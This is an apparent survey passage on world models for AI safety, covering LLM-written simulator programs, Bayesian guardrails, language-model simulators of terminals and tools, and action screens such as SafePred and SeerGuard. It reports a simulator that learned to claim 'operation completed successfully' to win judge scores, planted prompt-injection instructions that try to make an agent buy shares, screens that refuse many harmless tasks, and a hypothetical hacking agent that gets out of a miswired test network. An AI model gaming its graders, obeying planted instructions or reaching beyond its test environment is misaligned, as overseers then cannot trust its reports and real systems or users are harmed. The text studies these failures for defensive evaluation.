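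Even when the state correctly includes the worker, the transition model can still get the consequences wrong. For example, it might predict that the robot will stop within one metre on a polished floor where it needs two. Several studies in the survey found that a model's average accuracy, or its fit to past transitions, was a poor guide to the performance of a system that used it. A model may also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about the plans the robot selects, because the planner picks the plans with the best predicted outcomes.

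The size of an error is no guide to its importance. If the model put the collision risk at 0.01 instead of 0.02, it would be wrong by half, but the short route would appear to cost 20 and the robot would still go the long way. If the true risk were 0.007 and the model predicted 0.005, the much smaller error would change the choice. The survey calls an error decision-critical if it changes a relation that matters for safety, such as which plan is cheaper or which plans are allowed. For two models $M$ and $M'$, a state $z_t$ and a set of plans $\mathcal{A}_t$, it defines

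$$\text{DCE}(M, M') = \mathbf{1}\left[G(M, z_t, \mathcal{A}_t) \neq G(M', z_t, \mathcal{A}_t)\right]$$

where $G$ lists those relations, and the result is 1 if the two lists differ and 0 otherwise. This gives a more useful test of a simulator than its picture quality, but someone has to supply a reference model that is right about the doorway. The survey's compilers found few studies that follow an error all the way from a prediction to its consequences.

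The last step in the chain, from outcome to new data, can make a mistake permanent. If the collision risk is 0.02 per trip, the robot has a 55 per cent chance of passing the doorway 30 times without hitting anyone. If it does, its logs will contain 30 safe trips, and a model retrained on them would probably rate the short route as safer than before.

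## World models written as programs by AI

A program can express the rule for the risk at a warehouse doorway in a line or two that people can read, test and change, whereas an engineer can't find and correct that rule inside a learned simulator. The engineers behind ACAS X wrote their model by hand, but a system that works in many environments would need a new model for each. Since 2024, researchers have used large language models (LLMs) to write these programs. If experts fully audited such a program, it would rank as level 3 on the scale by Dalrymple and colleagues.

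### Writing, running and repairing the code

*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an early agent whose world model is a program written by an AI. The agent records the state before each action, the action, the state afterwards and any reward. GPT-4 reads a sample of these records and writes a Python function that should reproduce them. The agent runs the function on all the records, then sends GPT-4 the faulty code and the records it failed to reproduce, so that GPT-4 can try again.

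For example, the first program for a household robot might contain this rule:

```
next_state(state, action):
    if action is "take X from R" and robot is at R and X is in R:
        robot holds X
    return state
```

The robot then tries to take an apple from a closed fridge, and nothing happens. The program predicted that the robot would be holding the apple, so GPT-4 has to revise it:

```
next_state(state, action):
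    if action is "take X from R" and robot is at R and X is in R
       and R is not closed:
        robot holds X
    return state
```

WorldCoder learned this rule in AlfWorld, a simulated household. It also learned that food stops being hot when it cools, and that a closed fridge doesn't cool anything. Its programs there grew to more than 250 lines.

For a set of records $D$, the learned transition function $\hat{T}$ has to satisfy

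$$\hat{T}(s,a) = s' \quad \text{for every } (s, a, s') \in D$$

Many programs fit the agent's records but disagree about situations it hasn't tried. WorldCoder favors a program in which some sequence of actions reaches the goal. If the task is to open a door with a key and the agent has never found any reward, the program may predict a reward for touching the key, which at least leads the agent to the key. This optimism helps with exploration, but it is the wrong bias for a safety evaluator, which should take seriously any program that fits the records and predicts harm.

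Tang and colleagues prove that the agent reaches its goal within $\delta(K+1)$ actions, assuming that planning is perfect, the search always finds a suitable program, and the true rules are among the programs the search considers. $\delta$ is the greatest number of steps between any two states, and $K$ is the size of the largest set of observations in which none follows from the others. Each failed plan produces an observation that the current program got wrong, and there can be at most $K$ of these. With $\delta = 20$ and $K = 10$, the limit is 220 actions.

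In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder learned a working model from 50 actions, while deep reinforcement learning needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. GPT-4, which wrote the model, had almost certainly been trained on text about Sokoban. That training alone probably doesn't explain the result, because an agent that prompted GPT-4 for each move solved only 15 per cent of basic levels, and WorldCoder also learned a variant with teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them. Writing the model cost about $15 in LLM use, and the agent could then plan without calling GPT-4 again.

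All these environments were deterministic and described as lists of named objects. *CASSANDRA* (2026) compares WorldCoder with a method designed for random outcomes, in an environment where the reward is profit. WorldCoder could model only the variables that chance did not affect, so it could not model profit. A safety model must cover random outcomes too. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (Curtis, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses an LLM to guide the search for short probabilistic programs, which contain random choices. These programs also describe what the agent can observe and which starting states are likely.

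### Many small programs instead of one

A single program becomes hard to repair as it grows. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, ask the LLM for hundreds of small programs, called experts, each of which covers one regularity, such as "touching a skull kills the player". The model combines their predictions by multiplication:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid o_{1:t}, a_{1:t})^{\theta_i}$$

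Each $p_i$ is one expert's probability for the next observation, given all observations and actions so far, and $\theta_i$ is that expert's weight. An optimiser fits the weights to the recorded play and deletes experts with very low weights.

Suppose a player can move left, stay put or move right. The first expert gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 when someone presses "left". The second gives them 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 when there is a wall on the left. If both conditions hold and the experts' probabilities are raised to the power of their weights, 1 and 2, the products are 0.00225, 0.0405 and 0.000125. After rescaling, the player stays put with probability 0.94. Away from walls, the second expert gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect and the player moves left with probability 0.9.

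Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on two Atari video games. In Pong, the game ends when one side reaches 21 points, and the score is the agent's points minus its opponent's. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb ladders and avoid skulls to reach a key. They also made rearranged versions of both games, with more balls and opponents in Pong and more enemies and ladders in Montezuma's Revenge. For comparison, they included PPO, a standard method that learns by trial and error without a world model.

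| Agent | Experience | Pong | Pong, rearranged | Montezuma | Montezuma, rearranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | Under 1,000 frames of demonstration, then up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | The same | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned from far less data and was the only method to reach the key, which the demonstration never reached. But it lost at Pong by about 12 points, while PPO eventually won easily. WorldCoder's model of Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines of code, let the player fly around the screen and included bullets that don't exist in the game. PoE-World's model had more than 4,000 lines and correctly restricted the player to platforms and ladders.

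Even so, the larger model predicted the whole next observation correctly in only 31 per cent of randomly chosen frames. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had added rules that exclude physically impossible scenes. Removing these rules lowered accuracy only slightly, to 30 per cent, but reduced the planner's successes from five in nine attempts to two. As with learned simulators, average accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model was good enough for planning.

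Neither system worked from pixels. PoE-World relied on software that turns each image into a list of objects, and the researchers had to adapt that software by hand for each game. More recent projects apply the approach to realistic scenes. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a visual world in a program, and a video model draws that world. *BWM-Forge* (2026) describes systems that propose a mechanism from a video, run it as code, and revise it wherever the simulation differs from the recording.

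### Discovering the rules of an unfamiliar world

A game score depends on the planner as well as the model. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces WorldTest, which tests what an agent has learned about an environment without looking inside the agent. The agent explores without rewards and can restart the environment any number of times. It is told what kind of question will follow but not the details. When it chooses to stop, the test changes the environment and sets a goal that the agent can reliably achieve only if it has learned how the original worked.

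AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, each defined by a short program that the agent never sees. Each world has three tasks. In the first, the agent fills in hidden parts of the last frame of a sequence. In the second, it reports when altered rules first show up. In the third, it produces a series of actions that leads to a given arrangement. The second task is a small version of what a safety monitor must do when it checks whether a deployed system is still in the conditions its model describes.

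Warrier and colleagues gave the 129 tasks to 517 people and five leading AI models of 2025. The people did much better, which the researchers attribute to how people explored and updated their beliefs. WorldCoder's method helps with updating, because it rejects any program that contradicts a record. It helps less with exploration, since a program can fit every record simply because the agent never tried anything informative. The 2025 result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are much more capable.

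### Models of situations with several people

Unlike grid worlds, most situations in which an AI system might harm someone have no hidden program that determines the right answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can write models of such situations from a short description. In one scenario, a robot is arranging seats for a corporate dinner in Riyadh. The host company wants men and women to sit together, but a member of the venue's staff privately tells the robot that the venue prefers to separate them.

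The LLM has to turn the description into a partially observable stochastic game. This is a world model with several players, each of whom has their own actions and sees only part of the state. The next state depends on what all of them do:

$$\mathcal{P}(s' \mid s, a_1, \ldots, a_n)$$

The study uses three kinds of check, including mechanical and structural ones. The mechanical checks run the generated model and confirm, for example, that its probabilities add up to one and that its states are reachable. The structural check compares the generated model with a reference model. For the games, software first matches up players, states and actions that have different names, then compares what can happen in the first three steps. Coverage is the share of the reference that the generated model reproduces, precision is the share of the generated model that the reference supports, and the F1 score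 is their harmonic mean. If a generated model had 40 transitions, including 8 of the reference's 10, its coverage would be 0.8, its precision 0.2 and its F1 score 0.32.

For the third check, on meaning, Djaffal and colleagues want people to read each scenario and mark features as required, plausible or unacceptable. An LLM would flag possible omissions and inventions for these reviewers to consider. The researchers had not yet run this review, so their results on meaning come from automatic checks against criteria they wrote themselves.

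They tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Llama 3.3, Qwen 3.8 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

| Scenarios | Passed the mechanical checks | Mean F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Nine games with known rules | 134 of 135 | 0.37 |
| Open-ended situations | 104 of 135 | 0.43 |
| Situations that depend on local culture | 125 of 140 | 0.55 |

The last two F1 scores measure agreement with lists of expected features, so they aren't comparable with the first. In the games, only 28 of the 134 valid models matched the reference exactly, and the usual fault was extra structure. Claude Opus 5 produced valid models every time but had the lowest F1 score, 0.17. In one game it invented bids that the instructions ruled out and expanded a compact model to 101 states. In the open-ended situations, the other four LLMs mostly erred by leaving things out.

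The scoring method partly explains the low scores. Djaffal and colleagues used it to score ten hand-written models, and three of them scored between 0.68 and 0.78, mainly because they divided events more finely than the reference. A second method, which treats each model as an unordered collection of features, gave the LLMs' models of the games mean scores of 0.52 to 0.82. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can run correctly and still describe a different situation, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

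Without a reference, researchers can still run the mechanical checks and compare several models of the same scenario. In the open-ended situations, the average agreement between such models ranged from 0.15 to 0.67 across scenarios. Low agreement shows that the description leaves a lot open or that some of the models are wrong. High agreement is less informative, because all the LLMs might leave out the same person.

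Researchers can also change one detail of the description and see how the resulting model changes. In one scenario, a robot that supports a personnel department receives an anonymous complaint about a manager, with no evidence. When the description set the scenario in India, Llama 3.3 wrote a model in which the robot could go from analysing the evidence to taking action in two steps. With a label that referred to Native Americans in the United States, it wrote a chain of 16 states. The automatic scores for meaning hardly changed when descriptions named a country. Each version had only one sample, and nobody has yet established whether the differences between the models are unjustified.

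Such changes matter for the impact measures that Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues proposed, because software computes those measures from the model. If the LLM leaves out a way for the manager to appeal, a penalty for lost options can't include the loss of that option.

### Averaging over theories

Yoshua Bengio's proposed "Scientist AI" belongs at level 2 in the ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues, because it keeps many theories instead of one. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) describes it as a system that forms theories about the world but does not act in it. Its world model holds the theories and their probabilities, and its inference engine uses them to answer questions. When an AI agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

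Let $T$ be a theory and $D$ the data. The two calculations are

$$P(T \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid T)\,P(T)}{\sum_{T'} P(D \mid T')\,P(T')} \qquad P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\,P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

The prior $P(T)$ is higher for simpler theories, and the data then raise or lower each theory's probability. Suppose theory A is that a downpour hits the rainwater tank with probability 0.1 in any hour. Theory B is the same, except that the probability rises to 0.5 in the hour after a downpour. B needs an extra rule, so we give it a prior of 0.1 and A a prior of 0.9. The records show three downpours, and only one of them was followed by another in the next hour. The probability of what happened in those three following hours is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 under A and 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under B. By Bayes' rule, B's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.15.

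A downpour has just ended, the water is at level 8, and the controller proposes to hold. The flood risk is 0.1 under A and 0.5 under B, which averages to 0.16 when weighted by the theories' probabilities. If the limit is 0.12, a guardrail that used only the most probable theory, A, would allow the action, while one that used the average would block it.

PoE-World also combines many programs, but it multiplies their predictions. If one program gives harm a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.001, then with equal weights the average is about 0.25, while multiplying and rescaling gives 0.001. Multiplication makes sense when each program describes one part of the world, but when the programs are competing accounts of the same danger, it can hide a warning that averaging would preserve.

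The argument for this guardrail depends on the probabilities approaching the right values as data and computing power increase. More data will favour the true theory only if that theory, or one that makes the same predictions, starts with a probability above zero and the data distinguish it from its rivals. If the records contained no downpours, A and B would fit equally well, and B's probability would stay at 0.1 however many dry hours were recorded. The neural network that approximates the sums must also stay accurate in unfamiliar situations.

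Bengio argues that the amount of data required depends on the length of the leading theories, so an AI should need much less data than it would to learn the answers directly from examples. Worden doubts that neural networks can achieve this, because they learn many orders of magnitude more slowly than ideal Bayesian learning allows. PoE-World gives Bengio's claim some support, since it learned usable rules from less than a minute of play. But its LLM had already learned from an enormous amount of text and code, and PoE-World produced a single combined model without assigning probabilities to rival theories. WorldCoder also acts on one program at a time.

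Worden also objects that Bengio's short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and the inference engine, so nobody could prove general facts about either. As a partial remedy, he suggests using conventional software to check the probabilities by random sampling, because inferences, like proofs, are easier to check than to find. The accuracy of these checks improves predictably with computing power. They would detect a network that averaged badly over known theories, but not one that had failed to propose the crucial theory.

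His third objection is that a guardrail for a chatbot has to predict effects on the chatbot's users and on society, but theories of social behaviour have vague domains of validity and rarely predict much. Worden replies on Bengio's behalf that such theories can give wide ranges of outcomes, which would make the guardrail more cautious. But like the DNA screen, it would also block many harmless actions.

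### Whether a certifiable model must be symbolic

Worden goes further and argues that a world model used to certify an AI system can't be a neural network. He imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it passes 120 tests, any entry we haven't tested might be wrong. We trust a calculator because we have a short theory of how it works, from which we can prove that it multiplies any two numbers correctly. The only theory of a large neural network is a list of billions of connection weights, which is too complex for us to prove anything general from it. He concludes that engineers must build the world model from explicit symbols and conventional software.

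The premise is too strong. As in Skalse's chess example, success on randomly chosen cases limits the average error rate, here to at most about 2.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. An AI system might still seek out the wrong entries. Researchers have also proved general properties of neural networks, including the small ones that issue aircraft collision advisories. Those networks chose the advisories, but the model of how aircraft move consisted of equations. The aviation work refutes Worden's claim that nobody can prove anything general about a neural network, but it supports his view that the world model should be explicit.

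A world model can be explicit and still be inaccurate. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge was readable, but it let the player fly. A proof based on that program could be valid for the program but false for the real game. Such a mistake is easier to find in 100 lines than in PoE-World's 4,000, where each rule is clear but the prediction depends on how hundreds of fitted weights combine. Learned simulators also have an advantage over programs because they can represent things nobody knows how to name, such as the way a towel folds.

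*Code World Model* suggests a compromise in which code represents the facts that matter for safety and a neural network represents the appearance of the scene. Something still has to turn camera images or conversations into those facts. Worden wants conventional software to do this for language as well, and admits this is a challenging research problem. If a neural network does it instead, a proof about the program holds only when the network has described the situation correctly.

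Worden also proposes an "Engineer AI" that designs a device together with a theory of how it works, so that ordinary software can check the proof. As a small trial, he asked several AI services for a program that computes the area of a circle from three points where it crosses the axes, and an explanation of why the program is correct. Most succeeded, but some programs were wrong and some explanations didn't match the code. A proof checker could reject those answers, because geometry determines the area. No such theory determines what will happen in a kitchen or a personnel department, so people can only check a program about either one by comparing its predictions with what they observe.

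## Language models that predict the effects of computer actions

People can compare predictions with observations far more easily on a computer than in a kitchen. A terminal, the window where people type commands to control a computer, prints a response to each command, and software can record millions of these exchanges. Researchers train language models on these records to predict the next response directly, instead of writing a program that predicts it, as WorldCoder does. An AI agent can then practise on predicted responses, or check the likely result of a command before running it.

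Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, argues that agents should practise in simulation even though most computer actions are quick and use few resources. An agent that learns by trial and error on someone's live account might move the owner's money or do something else irreversible. A language model that simulates the account produces only text, so mistakes have no effect outside the simulation. Yang wants agents to use the real world sparingly, mainly to collect data and test what they have learned. That data would then be used to improve both the simulator and the agent.

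### One command and its effects

The simulator's input is a description $c$ of the environment, the responses $o$ and actions $a$ so far, and the proposed command $a_t$. Its output is a prediction of the next response:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid c, o_{\le t}, a_{\le t})$$

An agent that has to free disk space on an office computer might propose the command `rm -r old-project`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. If the command works, the terminal prints nothing, so a simulator that predicts an empty response is correct.

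The command may have had many effects that the terminal doesn't show. The folder may have held the only copy of a contract. If the office synchronises its folders, the files also disappear from colleagues' machines. If one of the files held the password a program uses to log in to a customer's account, the program will fail the next time it runs. The terminal's response is like the gauge on the rainwater tank, and the files, accounts and connected machines are like the water level.

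A real computer computes its response from its full state, but the language model has only the text so far. If the agent listed the folder's contents earlier, the model can use that list. Otherwise it has to guess the contents, and an empty response provides no evidence for correcting the guess.

### Qwen-AgentWorld

In June 2026, the Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba presented two language models that it had trained as simulators, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the models cover seven domains, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for language models to call outside tools such as databases. For phones, websites and desktops, the models read and write text descriptions of the screen instead of images. The table compares the smaller model with the general-purpose model that the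 team started from, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Domain | Action | Response to predict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP tool calls | A structured request | The tool's reply | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| Search | A query, or a request for a page | Results or page text | 26.0 | 36.7 |
| Terminal | A typed command | Printed output | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Software engineering | Reading, editing or running code | File contents, changes and errors | 47.6 | 65.6 |
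| Android phone | A tap, swipe or typed text | The next screen | 53.2 | 58.2 |
| Website | A click or typed text | The next page | 47.1 | 49.6 |
| Desktop | Mouse and keyboard input | The next state of the windows | 56.3 | 65.9 |

The team drew on more than ten million recorded interactions. In the first stage of training, the models learn to continue these records, along with texts on law, medicine, industrial control and other subjects, since simulating a hospital's software takes some knowledge of hospitals. Many tools reply by just repeating the request, so the training program ignores most of the text in those replies. In the second stage, the models learn to reason about a response before predicting it, using 7,094 worked examples.

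The third stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards the models for good predictions. Another language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factual accuracy, consistency with earlier steps, realism, and overall quality, which covers completeness and brevity. These scores make up 90% of the reward, and the rest comes from automatic right-or-wrong checks. During training, a model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully" to its predictions because they raised its scores. A simulator with this habit could report success after a command that had failed, which would make it dangerous as a safety check. The team countered the habit with the automatic checks and by requiring exact matches wherever only one answer is right.

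Zuo and colleagues tested the finished models by having a judge compare their predictions with 2,170 real responses from recordings of AI agents at work. The larger model scored 58.7, only slightly above GPT-5.4 at 58.3, and the model it was built from scored 54.7. Every model did worst on search, where the right answer depends on web pages that keep changing.

A simulator can score highly without correctly predicting what is on the real machine. In the terminal tests, the judge requires an exact match only where the command and the session determine the answer, and accepts any plausible content for files that existed before the session began. If the agent lists `old-project` before deleting it, the simulator can output a few made-up temporary files and still get full marks, even if the real folder holds the contract. This is a fair way to score a simulator without access to the machine,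 but the risk of deleting a folder depends on what is really in it.

The missing information also matters when agents train in the simulator. In an experiment with tool calls, training in a plain simulation lowered an agent's score on real software tasks from 32.4 to 31.5. When the simulator also received a summary of the hidden state and instructions on which errors to introduce, the agent's score rose to 36.1. Because the summary and the instructions were added together, the summary may not account for all of the improvement.

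Automatic checks also tested whether the simulators kept track of earlier changes, such as a file that the agent had written and later read. In the terminal, the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 51 per cent of these checks, and the best model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 56 per cent. The team chose these cases because they depend on earlier steps, so the failure rate in ordinary sessions should be lower. Across all the automatic checks, the larger model averaged 67.1. It ranks fourth in the paper's table, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models, although the paper describes it as second.

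### Training on the terminal alone

Zuo and colleagues also tested whether this kind of training carries over to other domains. They took a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that had not been trained as a simulator and applied reinforcement learning using only terminal data. After 100 steps, it predicted responses better in three other domains as well.

| Domain | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
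| Terminal | 32.8 | 47.0 | 14.2 |
| Software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 | 11.5 |
| Search | 20.2 | 32.0 | 11.8 |
| MCP tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 | 5.0 |

Shell commands and tool calls differ in syntax and structure, so the researchers conclude that the training reinforces general knowledge of how environments respond to actions and how errors spread. The result rules out the idea that the model learned only to imitate the look of a terminal.

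This transfer is weaker evidence for world knowledge. Terminal training is very unlikely to have taught the model what a search engine returns for a given query, yet its search score rose by nearly 12 points. The model may have become better at using facts it already had. It may also have learned what the judge scores highly, since the training reward and the test use the same five criteria. The gains appeared within the first ten steps, which fits either explanation. In a longer training run for the smaller simulator, the scores for format and quality made 90 per cent of their eventual gains within 90 steps, while consistency and realism took about 250. The transfer scores average all five criteria, so better presentation could account for much of the improvement.

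Another experiment gives better evidence that the training improves more than presentation. The same starting model learned to predict single responses and then worked as an agent, using tools over many steps. Its score rose from 33.3 to 39.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of terminal tasks, and from 62.3 to 71.3 on BFCL v4, a test of function calling, although the training data contained no function calls. In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list. Before training, it assumed that the mail server would choose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed, and it ran out of time trying to fix the routing. After training, it predicted that the server would reject the unknown recipient first, and it fixed the right setting.

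These results support the claim that some knowledge carries over between software environments. All four domains in the transfer test consist of text and share many conventions. A missing file causes an error, a failed step spoils the steps that depend on it, and a program can read back what it wrote earlier. The experiment didn't test how a patient responds to a drug or a customer reacts to an email, and those outcomes don't follow from such conventions.

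A harder test would change the rules, since video models also predicted well until conditions fell outside the range of their training data. Some of the automatic checks come close to this. They give the simulator an unusual condition, such as that a command must fail because of a particular software conflict, and check whether the prediction is consistent with it. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 59 per cent of these checks in the terminal, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

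### Screening actions by their predicted consequences

Agents can also use predictions to choose between actions. In *R-WoM* (2025), an agent proposes several actions and a world model simulates a few steps after each, because many computer actions are hard or impossible to undo. A safety screen must also judge whether the predicted result is harmful.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to predict the next screen and the longer-term effect of each proposed action. It doesn't simulate many steps because such predictions drift away from reality. The language model checks both predictions against a list of safety rules, and if it expects a violation, the agent has to propose something else. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gets a project to run by changing the computer's main version of Python. The change would probably pass a check of the current screen,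 but it breaks essential software that relied on the old version, and repairing that software may mean reinstalling the system.

With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the rules from 87 to 99 per cent on OS-Harm, a benchmark of computer tasks. On WASP, which plants malicious instructions on websites, the share rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent. A language model judged compliance on both benchmarks.

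The evidence about delayed harm is weaker. On the OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, compliance rose from 93.2 to 100 per cent. These percentages fit a set of 44 tasks, so the whole improvement comes from three of them. Adding a general safety warning to the agent's instructions also raised compliance to 100 per cent, but the agent then completed almost none of the tasks. The paper reports that SafePred completed 35 per cent of these tasks, the same as its figure for all tasks together. But the paper's other results imply a completion rate of about 25 per cent on these tasks, compared with 22.7 per cent without any screen.

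Chen and colleagues also had SafePred label individual actions as safe or unsafe. It was right 90.6 per cent of the time and raised false alarms on 4.5 per cent of the safe actions. They don't give the rate of missed harms, but it follows from these figures if we know the share $u$ of actions that were unsafe. With $m$ for the share of unsafe actions that SafePred missed,

$$0.094 = 0.045\,(1-u) + m\,u$$

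If half the actions were unsafe, it missed 14 per cent of the unsafe ones, and if one in ten was unsafe, it missed 54 per cent. It could therefore be more than 90 per cent accurate and still miss most of the unsafe actions.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SeerGuard*, report enough to calculate both error rates. Their system for phone agents rejects openly malicious requests, then predicts the result of each action in words and labels it safe or unsafe. In one test, a note on the phone contained a planted instruction to buy 100 shares, and SeerGuard stopped the agent from opening the trading app. The researchers also gave several models recordings of 102 harmful and 102 harmless tasks. Their published rates correspond to these numbers of errors:

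| Model | Missed harms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL | 37 | 28 |
| MobileWorld | 50 | 21 |
| OS-Sentinel | 19 | 54 |
| SeerGuard | 21 | 41 |

MobileWorld and SeerGuard both started from Qwen3-VL. MobileWorld was trained to predict screens but not to recognise risk. It answered 71.4 per cent of questions about the next screen correctly, compared with 70.2 per cent for Qwen3-VL, but missed 13 more harms than Qwen3-VL did. Predicting what will happen and recognising that it is harmful seem to be separate skills.

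The models in this test were given each recording in full, and judging a full recording is easier than stopping an action in time. SeerGuard scored 0.36 out of 1 for identifying the first unsafe step, about what it would score if it always picked a step three too early or three too late.

A second test used SeerGuard to block actions during 150 risky tasks and 100 harmless ones. The published score is $\alpha h + (1-\alpha)r$, where $h$ is the share of risky tasks that the agent completed and $r$ is the share of harmless tasks that it refused. Yu and colleagues give the score for several values of $\alpha$, so we can solve for $h$ and $r$. The Qwen3-VL agent with SeerGuard scored 0.135 at $\alpha = 0.8$ and 0.148 at $\alpha = 0.5$, which means it completed about 13% of the risky tasks and refused about 17% of the harmless ones.

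| Agent | Risky tasks completed, alone | With SeerGuard | Harmless tasks refused, alone | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 16% | 0% | 26% |
| Qwen3-VL | 43% | 13% | 0% | 17% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful completions but refused roughly a fifth of the harmless tasks. These refusals would matter more in ordinary use, where harmful tasks are rarer than in the tests. If one task in a thousand were harmful, a screen with SeerGuard's error rates on the recordings would raise about 400 false alarms per thousand tasks and have a four-in-five chance of catching the harmful one. With so many false alarms, users would probably start approving everything.

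*Towards Safe World Models* suggests looking for the point at which a prediction determines whether an action is taken. In these systems, a command runs once it is labelled "safe". SafePred bases this label on a description of the screen, the task and plan, the safety rules and the last seven steps. If none of these mentions that the office synchronises `old-project`, SafePred has no basis for predicting that deleting it will make colleagues lose their files.

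### Tests that people wrongly believe to be isolated

People also rely on models of computer environments, often without writing them down. To measure how well an AI system can attack computers, evaluators run it on machines they believe are isolated from other people's. If they are wrong, the test can do harm.

Suppose a company tells an agent to break into every machine it can find on a network of ten practice machines, but someone has connected the network to a customer's server by mistake. The agent has no reason to treat the server differently, so it breaks into that too and damages the customer's records.

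The company's model of the test leaves out a real machine that the agent can reach. In a model that contains only test machines, an attack can't harm anyone, so the estimated risk is zero however skilled the agent is. If the model includes real machines, the estimated risk rises with the agent's skill. Better predictions of the agent's behaviour would not correct the estimate, because the error is in the description of the agent's surroundings.

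Repeated runs also do not protect against such an error if they share one set-up. Suppose each set-up has a 1 per cent chance of being wrongly configured. If 1,000 agents each had their own, about 10 could reach real systems. If all 1,000 share one, there is a 99 per cent chance that none can and a 1 per cent chance that all can. A thousand runs without incident on a shared set-up may only mean that no agent has tried to leave it.

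A safety check that predicts the consequences of actions would also need a correct description of the test. If the description listed every reachable machine as part of the test, the check could predict the attack perfectly and still label it harmless. Run-time monitoring can catch this mistake, but only if it covers connections that should not exist. Evaluators could avoid the danger by using a language model to simulate the test machines, so that the agent's commands would not run on real ones. They would then learn less about the agent's skill, because an attack might succeed in the simulation when a real system would have stopped it.

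## Learned models of weather and of living cells

Weather services have spent decades refining software that solves the equations of the atmosphere, so learned weather models have an established method to compare against, unlike learned simulators of kitchens and terminals. Forecasters also find out within days whether a prediction was right, so researchers can score both kinds of weather model on millions of outcomes. Biologists have no comparable equations for predicting how a cell responds to an altered gene, and their learned models have had trouble making more accurate predictions than simple addition.

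### Simulating the atmosphere many times

Most comparisons use the physical system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). As ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains, a forecast starts with data assimilation, which combines readings from satellites, weather stations and aircraft with the previous short-range forecast to estimate the current state of the atmosphere. This estimate is called an analysis. Data assimilation is like correcting the predicted level of the rainwater tank with a gauge reading, but with millions of variables. Software then divides the atmosphere into a grid and approximately solves the equations for air, heat and moisture in short time steps.

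The atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast's starting state grow quickly. If an error of 0.1 degrees doubled every two days, it would reach nearly 13 degrees after two weeks. Nobody can measure the whole atmosphere exactly, so better equations would not remove this problem.

Forecasters therefore run the simulation many times from slightly different starting states, and call the set of runs an ensemble. ECMWF's physical ensemble, ENS, has 50 members. If 15 of them predict more than 35 degrees in London on Friday, the forecast probability is 30 per cent.

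### How GenCast generates possible forecasts

The first learned weather models to compete with physical ones produced a single forecast. Developers trained most of these models to minimise the average squared error, which is lowest when the forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high will be 34 degrees with probability 0.8 and 40 degrees with probability 0.2. The mean is 35.2 degrees, a temperature that won't occur. If the local record is 38, this forecast also doesn't show the one-in-five chance of breaking it.

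GenCast, from Google DeepMind, generates separate possible futures instead. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, trained it on 40 years of ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The state $X^t$ contains six surface variables, such as temperature, and six atmospheric variables at 13 pressure levels, on a global grid with a spacing of a quarter of a degree. GenCast predicts each state from the previous two:

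$$p(X^{1:T} \mid X^0, X^{-1}) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(X^{t+1} \mid X^t, X^{t-1})$$

Each GenCast step covers 12 hours, so 30 steps make a 15-day forecast. GenCast produces a step much as Dreamer 4 produces a frame of Minecraft, by starting from random noise and removing it in stages. The result is the change from the current state to the next. GenCast then repeats the process with the two latest states and new noise. Running the whole forecast again with different noise gives another possible future, and 50 runs make an ensemble. One run takes about eight minutes on a single specialised chip.

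Price and colleagues compared GenCast with ENS using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For ensemble members $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ and an observed value $y$, one common form is

$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|$$

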